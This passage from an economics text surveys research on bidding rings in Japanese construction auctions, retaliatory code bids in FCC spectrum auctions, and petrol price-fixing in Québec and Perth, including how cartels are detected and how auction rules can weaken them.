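| Members take turns | 0.62 | 0.76 |
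| Winner pays the loser 10 million after each auction | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Bid rotation, in which firms take turns winning, helps a ring of two because the loser of one contract is certain to win the next. It works less well in a larger ring, where the latest winner must wait longest for its next contract and so has the least to lose. With nine equal firms and no price floor, a ring that takes turns needs a discount factor (δ) of 0.92, while one that draws lots needs 0.90.

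### What happened when cities set floors

Chassang and Ortner (2018), in *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, tested this prediction on 10,533 auctions held by fourteen cities in Ibaraki prefecture between 2007 and 2016. The cities set their price ceilings at engineers' estimates of what each job should cost. The winning bids totalled only 7.5 per cent less than the ceilings, which could mean that the engineers were very accurate or that the builders were colluding.

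Six of the cities introduced a floor during those years. Officials wanted to stop builders from bidding so low that they would have to cut corners. Chassang and Ortner found no sign that local changes in bidding had prompted the policy. They compared each of these cities, before and after the change, with two cities of similar size and density that did not change their rules at the time.

The analysis covers winning bids above 80 per cent of the ceiling, roughly where the floors were. If builders compete and know one another's costs, the winning bid is the second-lowest builder's cost, or the floor if that is higher. A floor then raises winning bids that would have been below it and leaves the rest unchanged. If builders don't know one another's costs, some who would have bid just above the floor will drop to it, so the winning bids still above the floor will tend to be higher than before.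 A floor therefore can't lower the winning bids above it under either kind of competition, but it can if it weakens a bidding ring.

The best data came from Tsuchiura, a city of about 143,000 people that introduced a price floor in October 2009. The table shows winning bids as a percentage of the ceiling, alongside an estimate of what they would have been without the floor.

| Position among winning bids above 80% of the ceiling | Actual | Estimated without a floor |
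|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 83.3 | 88.4 |
| Lowest quarter | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| Middle | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Highest quarter | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| Highest tenth | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The lower bids fell by about five points, while the upper half hardly moved. Under a strict reading of the theory, no part of the range should rise, but the increases in the upper half are tiny and mostly within the margin of error. The average fell by 2.6 points in Tsuchiura and by 2.1 points in the six cities together.

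A floor might also attract new bidders, which would lower prices even if no ring weakened. Chassang and Ortner therefore separated firms that won often, which were more likely to belong to a ring, from the rest. In their model, a ring tries to keep newcomers out by bidding down to the newcomers' costs, so a newcomer that wins does so at its own cost or at the floor. A weaker ring should then lower members' winning bids above the floor but not newcomers', while more competition in general should lower both. Across the six cities, frequent winners' bids fell by 1.6 points more than those of other firms, whose fall of 0.8 points was too small to distinguish from zero. This difference is the strongest evidence that the floors worked by weakening rings.

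A bidding ring can stay large if it controls which members enter each auction, because the invited members can bid low enough to leave an uninvited one with no profit. In Tsuchiura, 82 of the 330 bidders took part often enough to count as possible members, but the average auction had fewer than four bidders. A price floor also limits the penalty for uninvited entry, and more firms, including likely ring members, took part after Tsuchiura introduced one. Large construction rings have existed elsewhere. In 2008, Britain's competition authority brought a case against 112 builders, and at least 80 admitted rigging bids.

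The cities may not have saved any money. When Chassang and Ortner included the lowest bids, the average winning bid fell by 1.5 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. They recommend setting the price floor at the lowest winning bid so far. Such a floor can only lower the price if the builders are colluding, and has no effect if they are competing.

### Signs of a ring in the bids

Researchers can also look for rings where auction rules haven't changed. Japan's national government keeps its price ceilings secret and asks for new bids if every bid is too high. If two competing firms bid almost the same amount in the first round, each should be about equally likely to be the lower bidder in the second. If the lowest bidder nearly always stays lowest while the second and third often change places, that is a sign of collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale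 Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, used these second rounds to study about 42,000 auctions worth some $40 billion. They identified more than 1,000 firms whose bidding was inconsistent with competition. Those firms won about 15,000 projects, or 37 per cent, though they may not have rigged all of them.

Another sign is a gap just above the winning bid. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found that very few losing bids in Japanese auctions come close to winning. A competing firm that expected such a gap would raise its bid a little, because it would earn more with almost no added risk of losing. They show that extreme versions of the pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever the firms know about one another.

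Bid rotation is harder to recognise, because competing firms can also appear to take turns. A builder with plenty of work may have higher costs and bid higher until it has finished some. Kawai, Nakabayashi and co-authors (2022) addressed this problem by looking only at auctions won by a very small margin. If the firms are competing, the narrow winners and narrow losers should have had about the same amount of work beforehand. If the narrow losers had usually won more contracts recently, the firms were probably taking turns.

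Ishii (2006), in *Collusion in Repeated Procurement Auction*, estimated the rule that one ring seems to have used to allocate paving contracts in Ibaraki City, Osaka. The ring tended to choose a member that had waited a long time since its last contract and had won little in the past. Occasional price wars broke out when outsiders took part.

Colluders can respond to these tests by changing how they bid. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that firms bid differently after an information disclosure, but their evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had started to hide it. A suspicious pattern also usually isn't enough to convict anyone. In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) explain that American courts in practice want evidence that firms communicated. Statistics are more useful for persuading a court to hear a case, after which the plaintiffs can demand the firms'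 internal documents.

### When members can lie about their costs

The firms in a ring have different costs. One builder may have idle machines near the site while another is fully booked, and the other members may not know which is which. The ring earns the most if the member with the lowest costs wins at the ceiling price, but if it chooses the winner this way, every member has a reason to claim that its own costs are the lowest.

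Suppose that each firm's cost is either 75 or 85 million yen, with equal chances in every auction, and the ceiling is still 100 million. The two firms report their costs to each other, the cheaper one wins, and they draw lots if they report the same cost. An expensive firm that tells the truth wins a quarter of the time and earns 3.75 million on average. If it claims to be cheap, it wins three-quarters of the time and earns 11.25 million. To keep it honest, the ring has to make a claim of low cost at least 7.5 million more expensive than a claim of high cost. (The charge can't exceed 12.5 million, or cheap firms would pretend to be expensive.)

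McAfee and McMillan (1992) contrasted strong rings, whose members can pay one another, with weak rings, whose members can't. In a strong ring, a firm that claims to have low costs can pay the other firm 7.5 million. The money stays within the ring, the firm with the lowest costs wins, and the two together earn an average of 22.5 million per auction. McAfee and McMillan found that a weak ring does best in a single auction when all its members bid the same amount and the winner is chosen at random, which earns 20 million in the example.

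They assumed that members would obey the ring, so the buyer's best response was to lower its ceiling. In the earlier example, with equal costs and no floor, a lower ceiling would reduce both the temptation to cheat and the penalty for cheating, so the ring would earn less but be no easier to break. Chassang and Ortner's advice to set a floor makes sense only because members have to be deterred from cheating.

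In a repeated auction, a ring that can't use money can compensate its members with future contracts. Athey and Bagwell (2004), in *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, describe a simple version with two auctions in each round. In the first, the firm with lower costs wins. In the second, the ring ignores costs and gives the first winner a smaller chance. With a discount factor of 0.9, a firm that won by claiming low costs would have about an 8 per cent chance of getting the next contract instead of 50 per cent, which is just enough of a loss to cancel the gain from lying. The ring earns 22.5 million in the first auction and 20 million in the second, an average of 21.25 million.

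Athey and Bagwell showed in 2001 that sufficiently patient firms can do better still. If both firms report the same cost, the ring's total profit is the same whichever one wins, so the ring can give the contract to the firm that is owed one. The lowest-cost firm can then win every time, at the highest price the buyer will pay.

Repaying firms with later contracts works less well when costs change slowly. A firm that had high costs at the last auction probably still does, so repaying it often gives the work to a higher-cost builder. Firms also have a new reason to lie about their costs, since what they report now affects what the others believe about them in later auctions. Athey and Bagwell find that if costs never change, patient firms usually do best by charging the highest possible price and sharing the work equally, without trying to find out who is cheapest.

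In *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (2004), Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico reach a similar conclusion for rings that treat all members alike. A ring may have to do this if the buyer announces the winning bid but not the winner. Such a ring can't make one member repay another, so it has to deter false claims of low costs with price wars or by requiring firms that claim low costs to bid lower. In the example, they would have to bid 90 million instead of 100 million. A high-cost firm that lied would then earn 5 million three-quarters of the time, which on average is no more than it would earn by being honest. But the ring's profit would fall to 15 million per auction, compared with 20 million if both firms always bid 100 million.

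The ring therefore earns more if it stops asking its members about their costs. When costs can take any value in a range, the advantage is even larger, because a scheme of this kind that always selects the firm with the lowest costs earns no more than competition would. Under fairly common assumptions about costs, patient firms should all charge the same fixed price and have no price wars. This could explain why bidding rings often submit identical bids.

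A fixed price removes firms' reason to lie about their costs, but a firm can still undercut it, and is most tempted to when its costs are low. If members aren't patient enough to resist, the ring may let a low-cost firm reduce its price without punishment. To an outsider, this permitted discount would look much like cheating.

Communication among members also matters. Aoyagi (2003) studied bid rotation in rings whose members communicate before each auction and use the prospect of future contracts instead of payments. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn (2004) assumed that members do not communicate, and found that a ring can still collude but always earns less than it would if the lowest-cost member won every contract.

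### Keeping the losers in the dark

On 22 August 2006, five builders bid to rebuild part of a public housing complex in Kumatori, a town in Osaka prefecture. Imakatsu Construction won with a bid of 630 million yen. The others bid 705, 707, 710 and 723 million, all above the ceiling of 657 million. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) uses court records to explain why Imakatsu bid so much less than it seemed to need to.

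The builders belonged to a ring that took turns winning the town's contracts. This contract was about 17 times the size of their usual ones, so the other members had an unusually strong temptation to underbid Imakatsu, the chosen winner. Imakatsu's owner had their copies of the project plans collected straight after the town handed them out, which made it hard for them to estimate the cost. The ring normally told the losers what to bid two days in advance. This time a go-between waited until the day of the auction, then showed each loser a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen, without revealing Imakatsu's bid. In March 2008 a court sentenced Imakatsu's owner to 18 months in prison for rigging the auction. Residents later sued to make the town claim damages for other rigged contracts, and the court in that case found that the ring had chosen such high losing bids to make Imakatsu's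 bid hard to guess.

In the earlier example, two firms each have costs of 80 million yen, and the ceiling is 100 million. If a firm caught disobeying would lose future profits worth 8 million, and the designated loser knows the winning bid, the ring can't set that bid above 88 million. At any higher price, the loser would gain more by undercutting the bid and taking the contract than it would lose in future profits.

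The ring can raise the average price to about 93.5 million if the designated winner chooses its bid at random and keeps it secret. Half the time it bids 96 million, and otherwise it bids between 88 and 96 million, with the odds set so that its chance of bidding above any figure b in that range is 8/(b − 80). A designated loser that bids 92 million has a two-thirds chance of winning and making 12 million, so cheating gains it 8 million on average, exactly what it would lose in future profits. At 95.99 million, it would make about 16 million but win only about half the time. No bid gains the cheater more on average than it loses in future profits.

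The winner is also tempted to cheat, because when the randomly chosen bid is 88 million, it would rather bid 95.99 million. The go-between deters this by choosing the bid and reporting the winner if it bids anything else. A ring of three or more firms doesn't need a go-between. Two losers each send the winner a secret random number, the winner calculates its bid from the two numbers, and the losers reveal them after the auction so that everyone can check the bid.

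Kawai and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the Kumatori ring. Without secrecy, the ring could have charged the full ceiling only on contracts up to about 211 million yen. Secrecy raised that limit to about 330 million and increased the ring's estimated profit by as much as 56 per cent. The profit estimate depends heavily on how often very large contracts come up, and the data contain only one. However, the gap between the two lowest bids fits the model. It was 11.4 per cent of the ceiling in the housing auction. In the other auctions this group of firms entered, it was never more than 4 per cent and usually no more than about 1 per cent.

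The threat in this scheme works only if the town publishes the losing bids, because the ring can then detect a designated loser who tries to undercut and fails. If the town published only the winning bid, a failed attempt would go unpunished, and the loser might as well try. The ring would have to go back to a predictable bid of 88 million.

In *Mediated Collusion*, Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2024) work out what a go-between can achieve if the ring doesn't have to choose a winner in advance. The go-between privately recommends a bid to each firm and can end the collusion if a firm disobeys. The table applies their results to the two firms in the example.

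| How the ring bids | What the town has to publish | Average winning bid (million yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Designated winner, whose bid the loser knows | Winner's name | 88 |
| Designated winner with a secret random bid | All bids | 93.5 |
| Both firms make the same bid | Winner's name and bid | 96 |
| Go-between recommends bids to both firms | All bids | At least 99.3 |

Submitting identical bids works better than designating a loser, because each firm has an even chance of winning and so has less to gain by cheating. If both firms bid 96 million, a firm that cheats gains 8 million, exactly the amount it stands to lose. This works only if the town publishes the winning bid. If the town publishes only the winner's name, a firm can bid slightly less and pretend to have won the tie-breaking draw.

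A go-between can do better by keeping both firms uncertain. In the scheme behind the last row, the go-between tells both to bid 100 million two times out of three. Otherwise it tells one to bid 100 million and the other to bid between 96 and 100 million. A firm told to bid 100 million thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival got the same instruction, so it has a reasonable chance of winning if it obeys and some chance of losing even if it cheats.

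Ortner and colleagues find that in their model, publishing the losing bids generally doesn't increase what a ring can earn unless it has a go-between, although Stigler thought publishing every bid was ideal for catching price-cutters. The advantage over bid rotation also disappears as the number of firms grows, because almost every firm then expects to lose anyway. Real rings have other reasons to take turns, since preparing a serious bid costs money and a builder that has just won a large job may not have the capacity for another.

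The go-between needs no special skill, but it should not share in the profits, or it will be tempted to recommend higher bids than the scheme allows. A ring of stamp dealers in New York paid a taxi driver $30 an hour, plus $50 per auction from each participant, to do this job. Software could also do it. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies a pricing algorithm that observes demand or costs and controls how much of this information competing firms receive. The most profitable policy is to withhold some of it, which makes prices more rigid and sometimes pushes them above the monopoly level.

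Towns could make bidding rings harder to enforce by publishing only the winning bid. They would still need to keep the losing bids for investigators, because several tests for collusion depend on them.

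## The American spectrum auctions: retaliation inside a single auction

When the US government began to auction radio licences in 1994, it published every bid after every round, along with the bidder's name. Bidders could punish a cheat in the next round of the same auction by bidding up another licence that the cheat wanted, whereas members of a Japanese construction ring had to wait for later contracts.

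### One sale as a repeated game

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold many licences at once. In each round, bidders could raise the highest bid on any licence, usually by at least 5 to 15 per cent. The auction ended only when a round passed without a new bid on any licence, and each licence then went to its highest bidder. The DEF auction, named after three blocks of frequencies, ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and lasted 276 rounds. It offered one licence per block in each of 493 areas, 1,479 in all. The FCC reserved block F for smaller firms, which paid on easy terms.

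The rounds work like the periods of a repeated game, and a bidder can punish a rival by bidding against it on other licences. But nobody earns anything until the auction closes, and it can't close while anyone still wants to bid. Unlike a firm that cuts its price, a bidder that breaks an understanding therefore can't collect its gain before its rivals respond, so the discount factor hardly matters. There is also no known last round in which cheating would be safe.

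### US West and McLeod

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a dispute between two telephone companies, US West and McLeod, over a licence for Rochester, Minnesota. The table shows the bids in dollars, omitting the earlier bids on Rochester.

| Round | Rochester, Minnesota | Waterloo, Iowa | Marshalltown, Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod 287,000 | McLeod 56,000 |
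| 58 | McLeod 795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West 875,000 | US West 313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod 345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod 963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West 1,059,000 | | US West 62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod 69,000 |
| 68 | | AT&T 371,000 | |

In round 59, US West outbid McLeod in Waterloo, which McLeod had held unchallenged since round 24. The last three digits of the bid, 378, were the FCC's number for Rochester. McLeod took Waterloo back but bid on Rochester again in round 62. US West then outbid McLeod in Rochester and Marshalltown, with the Marshalltown bid also ending in 378, and retaliated in Cedar Rapids, Davenport and Iowa City as well. McLeod recovered Marshalltown and never bid on Rochester again.

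The retaliation in the table cost McLeod very little. McLeod paid $13,000 more for Marshalltown, and it never paid the extra $58,000 it had bid for Waterloo, because AT&T outbid it there. If US West's bids deterred McLeod, they did so by signaling that US West would make more of them. But McLeod may instead have reached the most it was willing to pay for Rochester, and the bids are consistent with both explanations.

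Cramton and Schwartz call a bid with such a number in its last digits a code bid. A firm might bid on a new licence for many innocent reasons, but the code let the rival see that this bid was a punishment and what it was for. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1998) describes how another bidder, Mercury, used these codes. Mercury was competing with High Plains for the block F licence in Lubbock, Texas, and High Plains also held the high bid in nearby Amarillo. Mercury first bid on Lubbock with Amarillo's number, as a warning, and then on Amarillo with Lubbock's number. High Plains stopped bidding on Lubbock, and Mercury made no further bids on Amarillo.

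Mercury won the block F licence for Lubbock for $2.33 million. High Plains later paid $2.38 million for a similar Lubbock licence in block E, which came without block F's discount and cheap loans. Cramton and Schwartz estimate that those terms halved the real cost of a licence, so High Plains might have bid up to about $4.76 million for the block F licence it gave up.

The Department of Justice sued Mercury and two other firms in 1998, arguing that a firm could use a coded bid to invite a rival to collude as plainly as in a meeting or phone call. The firms settled without admitting or denying guilt and promised not to use such bids.

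### What a retaliating bid can cost

In a price war, the firms punishing a cheat lose profit too. In an auction, a retaliating bid costs nothing if the rival outbids it, but if the rival doesn't, the retaliator has to buy a licence it didn't want.

Let p be the retaliating bid and v what that licence is worth to the retaliator. Let r be the chance that the rival bids again. If it does, suppose that the retaliation has made it more likely, by a probability c, to give up the contested licence, which would save the retaliator G. Retaliation is worthwhile when

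$$r\,c\,G \;\ge\; (1-r)(p-v).$$

Suppose that Waterloo was worth only $200,000 to US West, so winning it at $313,378 would have lost the company about $113,000. Suppose also that McLeod's withdrawal from Rochester saved US West two further bid increases of 10 per cent, or about $222,000. If McLeod had a 95 per cent chance of retaking Waterloo, the retaliation was worthwhile if it made McLeod at least 3 percentage points more likely to give up Rochester. If the chance of retaking Waterloo was 50 per cent, the minimum rises to 51 points.

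The best target is therefore a licence that the rival holds at a price well below what it would pay, because the rival will almost certainly bid again and has a lot of profit to lose. As the price approaches the rival's limit, the threat becomes weaker and riskier to carry out. A retaliator could reduce its risk by withdrawing its bid, though it might have to pay the FCC a penalty. The rival could then return at its old price, having received the warning.

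### Dividing the licences

Bidders may be able to divide licences without anyone having to retaliate. Brusco and Lopomo (2002), in *Collusion via Signalling in Simultaneous Ascending Bid Auctions with Heterogeneous Objects*, showed that this can be an equilibrium of a single auction. With two bidders and two items, each bidder opens on the item it values more. If they open on different items, both stop bidding. If one then bids on the other's item, both bid competitively, up to their full values on both items. The threat is credible because competitive bidding is itself an equilibrium.

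*Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities* (Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, 2001) gives an example in which the first bidder values item A at 96 and item B at 72, while the second values them at 6 and 54. If they compete, the first bidder wins A for 6 and B for 54, for a profit of 108. If the first instead takes A and the second takes B, each at the minimum price of 1, the first makes 95 and the second makes 53, while the seller gets 2 instead of 60.

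The first bidder would earn more by competing, but it doesn't know that. It knows only that its rival opened on B and so presumably values B more than A. If every value from 0 to 100 was equally likely beforehand, competing would earn the first bidder about 75 on average, so it expects to do better by settling for A.

This simple division fails if the rival is likely to place low values on the items. A bidder that values each item at 100 makes almost 100 by taking one of them at a negligible price. If it competes for both, it makes on average 200 minus the sum of the rival's values for the two items. It will therefore prefer to compete if the rival values each item at less than 50 on average.

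More bidders also make collusion less profitable. Bidders have to compete until only two remain, and by then the price may already be high. Brusco and Lopomo find that the scope for collusion narrows as the number of bidders per item rises, so an auction of a few licences with many bidders should be fairly safe from it. In Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's laboratory auctions of two items, pairs of bidders often colluded by communicating only through their bids, but groups of five showed no sign of collusion.

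In Brusco and Lopomo's model, collusion can also survive large complementarities, even though a bidder that wants neighbouring licences as a set loses a lot by accepting only one. Suppose that winning both items is worth an extra 101 to either bidder. Neither gets this extra value if they divide the items, but if they compete, the seller gets it, because both are willing to pay for it. The first bidder still makes 108 from competing. Without knowing its rival's values, though, it would expect only about 69, compared with 95 from dividing the items.

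In *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, a later version of their study, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk found that moderate complementarities could make collusion less likely. Pairs of bidders that did collude often took turns winning both items. This kept the extra value of winning them together, but it was possible only because the pairs met in a series of auctions.

### Did retaliation lower prices?

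The DEF auction had many small licences and fairly weak competition, which are good conditions for dividing a market. To find retaliation, Cramton and Schwartz searched its 23,157 bids by computer for cases in which a bidder lost the lead on one licence and then promptly outbid the rival who had taken it on another licence in which the bidder had shown no recent interest. After checking the candidates by hand, they counted 37 bouts of retaliation, some involving several licences. They warn that their evidence is circumstantial and that some apparent signals may be coincidences.

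Six of the 153 bidders started 32 of these bouts: AT&T, US West, Mercury, NorthCoast, OPCSE and 21st Century. Together they won 476 licences, which made up about 40 per cent of the spectrum weighted by population. The table shows what they paid per resident of the areas they won.

| Blocks | Six signalling bidders | All other bidders | Others, excluding Sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | $2.52 | $4.34 | $3.58 |
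| F | $1.67 | $1.65 | $1.65 |

Sprint alone accounts for much of the gap in blocks D and E. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between areas, Cramton and Schwartz still find that the six paid significantly less there. Their estimates imply a discount of about 31 per cent in blocks D and E, and a less certain 16 per cent in block F. (They report 36 and 18 per cent because they divide the gap by the average of the two prices.)

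The licences that bidders won through retaliation were hardly any cheaper than expected. Cramton and Schwartz estimate that they sold for a total of $12 million to $18 million less than expected, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion, and one licence in Seattle accounted for more than half of that difference. Retaliation also raised the prices of the licences used as punishment by about $5.5 million.

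The threats could have done harm despite these small figures. Bidders retaliate where a rival is already pushing up the price, so the licences involved would tend to be expensive anyway. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so it may also lower prices on licences with no recorded retaliation.

The case for a large effect therefore rests on comparing six bidders with the rest, and the six may have differed in other ways, such as being better at finding bargains or readier to stop bidding once they had enough licences. Cramton and Schwartz's slides for *Collusive Bidding* offer some further evidence about AT&T. The D and E licences for an area were almost identical, so a newcomer should normally have bid on the cheaper one. When one licence cost 25 per cent more than the other, rivals still chose the more expensive one 31 per cent of the time if AT&T held the high bid on the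 cheaper one, compared with 18 per cent if one of five smaller bidders held it.

Fear of retaliation would explain this, but so would a belief among bidders that AT&T would outbid them anyway. Threats probably lowered some prices in the DEF auction, though these data can't show by how much.

### Changing the rules

The FCC fined Mercury $650,000 for its code bids but later dropped the fine because it had not given bidders enough notice that such bids were forbidden. It then changed the auction rules. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes the new rules, which weakened different parts of the threat of retaliation.

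From its sixteenth auction, the FCC made bidders choose from a short menu of amounts, so they could no longer spell out an area's number in a bid. They could still punish a rival by bidding on its licences. In the earlier DEF auction, retaliators had won the licence they wanted about half the time whether or not they used codes (12 of 23 bouts with codes, 7 of 14 without). NorthCoast, for instance, had been competing with NextWave for Canton, Ohio, when it bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than 100 rounds. NextWave paid $256,000 more to keep Harrisburg and let NorthCoast have Canton.

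The same thing happened under the menu system. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii. T-Mobile immediately took back Hawaii and outbid Cavalier for Columbia, Missouri, where it had never bid before. Cavalier recovered Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

Bidders can also propose a division through ordinary prices. In a German auction in 1999, Mannesmann opened at 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks of spectrum and 20 million on the other five (Klemperer 2002). New bids had to be at least 10 per cent higher, so the lowest bid that could beat 18.18 million was about 20 million. T-Mobil took this as an offer to share the blocks equally, and the auction ended after two rounds.

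The FCC also limited bid withdrawals, which made it harder for a retaliator to avoid buying a licence it didn't want. Minimum opening bids, which the FCC had not used in the DEF auction, raised the price of ending up with one. They also reduced what bidders could save by dividing the licences among themselves at low prices.

Hiding bidders' names makes it hard to penalise a particular rival. The FCC had considered hiding them in the 2006 auction, but only if competition looked weak. It would judge competition strong enough if bidders' deposits allowed them to bid for at least three times the spectrum on offer. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public and T-Mobile could see whom to punish. In the 2008 auction of the 700 MHz band, the FCC published only the highest bid on each licence and kept the names secret until the auction ended.

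By their strictest measure, Bajari and Yeo counted 38 bouts of apparent retaliation in 2006 and 17 in 2008, although the 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids. Bidders in 2008 couldn't see whom they were outbidding, so some of those 17 bouts were probably coincidences, as were some of the 38. Bajari and Yeo caution that the licences and the industry had also changed, so the new rule hiding bidders' identities may not explain the whole difference.

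Hiding bidders' names can also hurt honest bidders. A firm may care which competitor will own the neighbouring licences, and MetroPCS, a smaller company, argued that lenders were reassured by seeing who else was bidding. Cramton and Schwartz recommend hiding names when competition is weak, along with setting higher minimum prices and offering licences for larger areas, so that bidders have fewer licences to divide among themselves.

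Another option is to let prices rise automatically, so that bidders choose only when to drop out. According to *On Some Collusive and Signaling Equilibria in Ascending Auctions for Multiple Objects*, this rules out many of the signalling schemes available when bidders name their own prices, but some schemes based on retaliation still work.

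## Petrol stations: penalties when every price is posted

The FCC could weaken retaliation in its auctions by hiding bidders' names, but petrol stations post their prices on large signs, so rivals can see who has cut prices. They also sell almost the same product and compete with the same neighbours every day. A station owner who drives past a rival and sees a lower price can respond within the hour.

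### What a fast response is worth

Suppose two neighbouring stations each sell 100 litres an hour at 12 cents above cost, earning €12 an hour. A station that undercuts slightly and takes all the other's customers gains almost €12 if the rival responds after an hour, and almost €288 if the rival takes a day. In both cases, the competition that follows costs the station that undercut up to €288 a day.

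A faster response shortens each period in the incentive condition, which brings δ closer to 1. The table assumes an interest rate of 5 per cent a year. Its last column comes from the earlier result that n equal sellers need a δ of at least 1 − 1/n.

| Time before rivals respond | δ per period | Most equal sellers that could collude |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 0.952 | 21 |
| A month | 0.9959 | 246 |
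| A week | 0.99906 | about 1,070 |
| A day | 0.99987 | about 7,500 |
| An hour | 0.999994 | about 180,000 |

Neither the last column nor the earlier figure of a hundred firms is a forecast, but the column shows that impatience is rarely the obstacle to collusion in this market. Stations still have to agree on a price, and some may earn so much under competition that even a very fast response would not deter them from undercutting it.

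### Québec: letting the strongest stations move last

In June 2004 a newspaper in Victoriaville, a Québec town of about 40,000 people, interviewed a station owner who said other owners had harassed him for refusing to fix prices. Canada's Competition Bureau recorded suspects' telephone calls in 2005 and 2006. Clark and Houde (2013), in *Collusion with Asymmetric Retailers*, used the Bureau's summaries of the calls to work out how stations in Victoriaville, Thetford Mines, Sherbrooke and Magog had fixed prices. The Bureau's agents chose what to include in the summaries, and Clark was an expert in a class action against the companies. By September 2012, seven companies and 27 people had pleaded guilty, with company fines of up to C$1.85 million. Charges against some others, including the convenience-store chain Couche-Tard, had been stayed.

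Arranging a price rise in Victoriaville took 65 phone calls on average. The leader, who ran the local Shell stations, first agreed on a new price and starting time with Couche-Tard and other active members. He then called Ultramar, a chain with its own refinery, and two big-box retailers, and proposed that they start later. Sometimes they bargained the price down. Ultramar and the big-box stores raised their prices about two and a half hours after the leader. In Thetford Mines, Ultramar waited about an hour, and in Sherbrooke it could wait five or six. One Sherbrooke manager complained that cars were queuing into the street at Ultramar.

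This looks like poor discipline, but Clark and Houde argue that the delays were a payment to the firms with the most to gain from cheating. Suppose that two firms sell the same petrol and that one has lower costs. Let p be the low-cost firm's margin at the collusive price and c its cost advantage. If the two compete, the low-cost firm takes the whole market at a margin of c, and the other earns nothing. The low-cost firm will therefore collude only if its share s of collusive sales satisfies

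$$s \;\ge\; (1-\delta)+\delta\,\frac{c}{p}.$$

If p is 8 cents and c is 2 cents, a low-cost firm with half the sales needs a δ of 0.67, and its rival needs 0.5. If the low-cost firm gets 57 per cent of sales, both need 0.57. If c is 5 cents, the low-cost firm needs at least 62.5 per cent of sales however quickly its rival responds, so an equal split can't sustain collusion at any δ.

The vitamin producers could shift sales by buying from one another, but a petrol station can't decide where drivers fill up. If every station charges the same price, sales depend on location and convenience. (A common price can also send drivers to the wrong stations. In *Misallocation in Differentiated Product Markets*, Chaves, Clark and colleagues (2025) attribute 80 per cent of the allocative gains from marginal-cost pricing in Québec City to correcting this.) But a station gets extra sales while it is briefly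 cheaper than the others, and the cartel could arrange this by letting it raise its price last.

Clark and Houde estimate that the delays raised the favoured stations' sales by about 4 per cent in Victoriaville and 6 per cent in the other markets. The other stations lost only about 1 per cent of their sales, because there were many more of them. They assume that a delay of about half a day captures a full day's demand, since drivers hurry to fill up before the price rises. This may overstate the effect, especially in Thetford Mines, where Ultramar waited only about an hour.

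They also simulated how long a price war would have had to last to keep every firm in Victoriaville from cheating between 2002 and 2004. Québec's legal price floor limits how severe a war can be, so they tried two versions of it.

| Price during the war | How drivers choose | Weeks of war needed with delays | Weeks needed without delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic floor | Price, location and quality | 15 | 15 |
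| Floor plus 3 cents | Price, location and quality | 35 | 41 |
| Basic floor | Always the cheapest | 67 | 76 |
| Floor plus 3 cents | Always the cheapest | 144 | 171 |

The wars are so long partly because the simulation uses a δ of 0.99 a week, which values next year's dollar at 59 cents, and makes rivals wait a week before responding. The comparisons between rows are more useful than the lengths themselves. Delays shorten the war needed to deter cheating in three of the four versions, and a higher floor more than doubles it, much as price floors weakened the penalties in Japanese construction rings.

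The real cartel was slow to punish, although it could see every price. In the two cases of cheating that the calls document, the leaders first tried to stop the offenders with threats and intimidation. Several weeks after the cheating began, the low-cost firms started a price war by refusing to raise their prices and selling at the floor. Victoriaville's prices stayed within a cent of the floor for five weeks in early 2005, and callers described this as punishment for a dissident. The leaders owned many stations and would have lost heavily in a price war, which is probably why they preferred to make threats by phone. Warnings could come quickly, though. When a Sherbrooke station cut its price because it was replacing a storage tank, it was told at once that this would mean a price war.

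The other retailers made an exception for Ultramar, which advertised a low-price guarantee, and let it cut prices without warning. It started nine of the ten cuts documented in Victoriaville, and the others matched them quickly without retaliating. Anyone watching only the posted prices might have mistaken this agreed routine for punishment.

After the Bureau began its searches in May 2006, the typical margin in Victoriaville fell to about a cent above the floor. In a companion paper, Clark and Houde (2014) found that prices in the four cities had been rising in large steps and falling in small ones. The difference shrank after the cartel collapsed, mostly because the cuts became larger.

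### Perth: teaching rivals a pattern

In Perth, Australia, stations reached a similar result without any known telephone calls. Since 2001 a state programme called Fuelwatch has required every station to submit the next day's price by 2 p.m. The state publishes all the prices that afternoon, and each applies for 24 hours from 6 a.m. the next day. A station that cheats therefore has a full day before its rivals can respond, much longer than in Québec, but they are sure to notice.

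In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) studied 1.6 million of these prices, from 2001 to the start of 2015. Prices moved in cycles, jumping by about 11 cents a litre and then falling a little each day until the next jump. The firms found it hard to decide who should raise its price first, because that firm would lose customers until the others followed.

BP, with about 22 per cent of the stations, was the price leader. From April 2009 it raised its prices every Wednesday, and its rivals followed on Thursday. In August, Caltex switched to Friday and the others went with it, so BP was 10 to 15 per cent more expensive than its rivals for two days each week. BP kept to Wednesday until the end of November, then moved to Friday too. Without a leader, the cycle became unstable for about three months. Byrne and de Roos call the episode a price war between BP and Caltex, though BP seems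 to have punished its rivals mainly by no longer raising its prices first.

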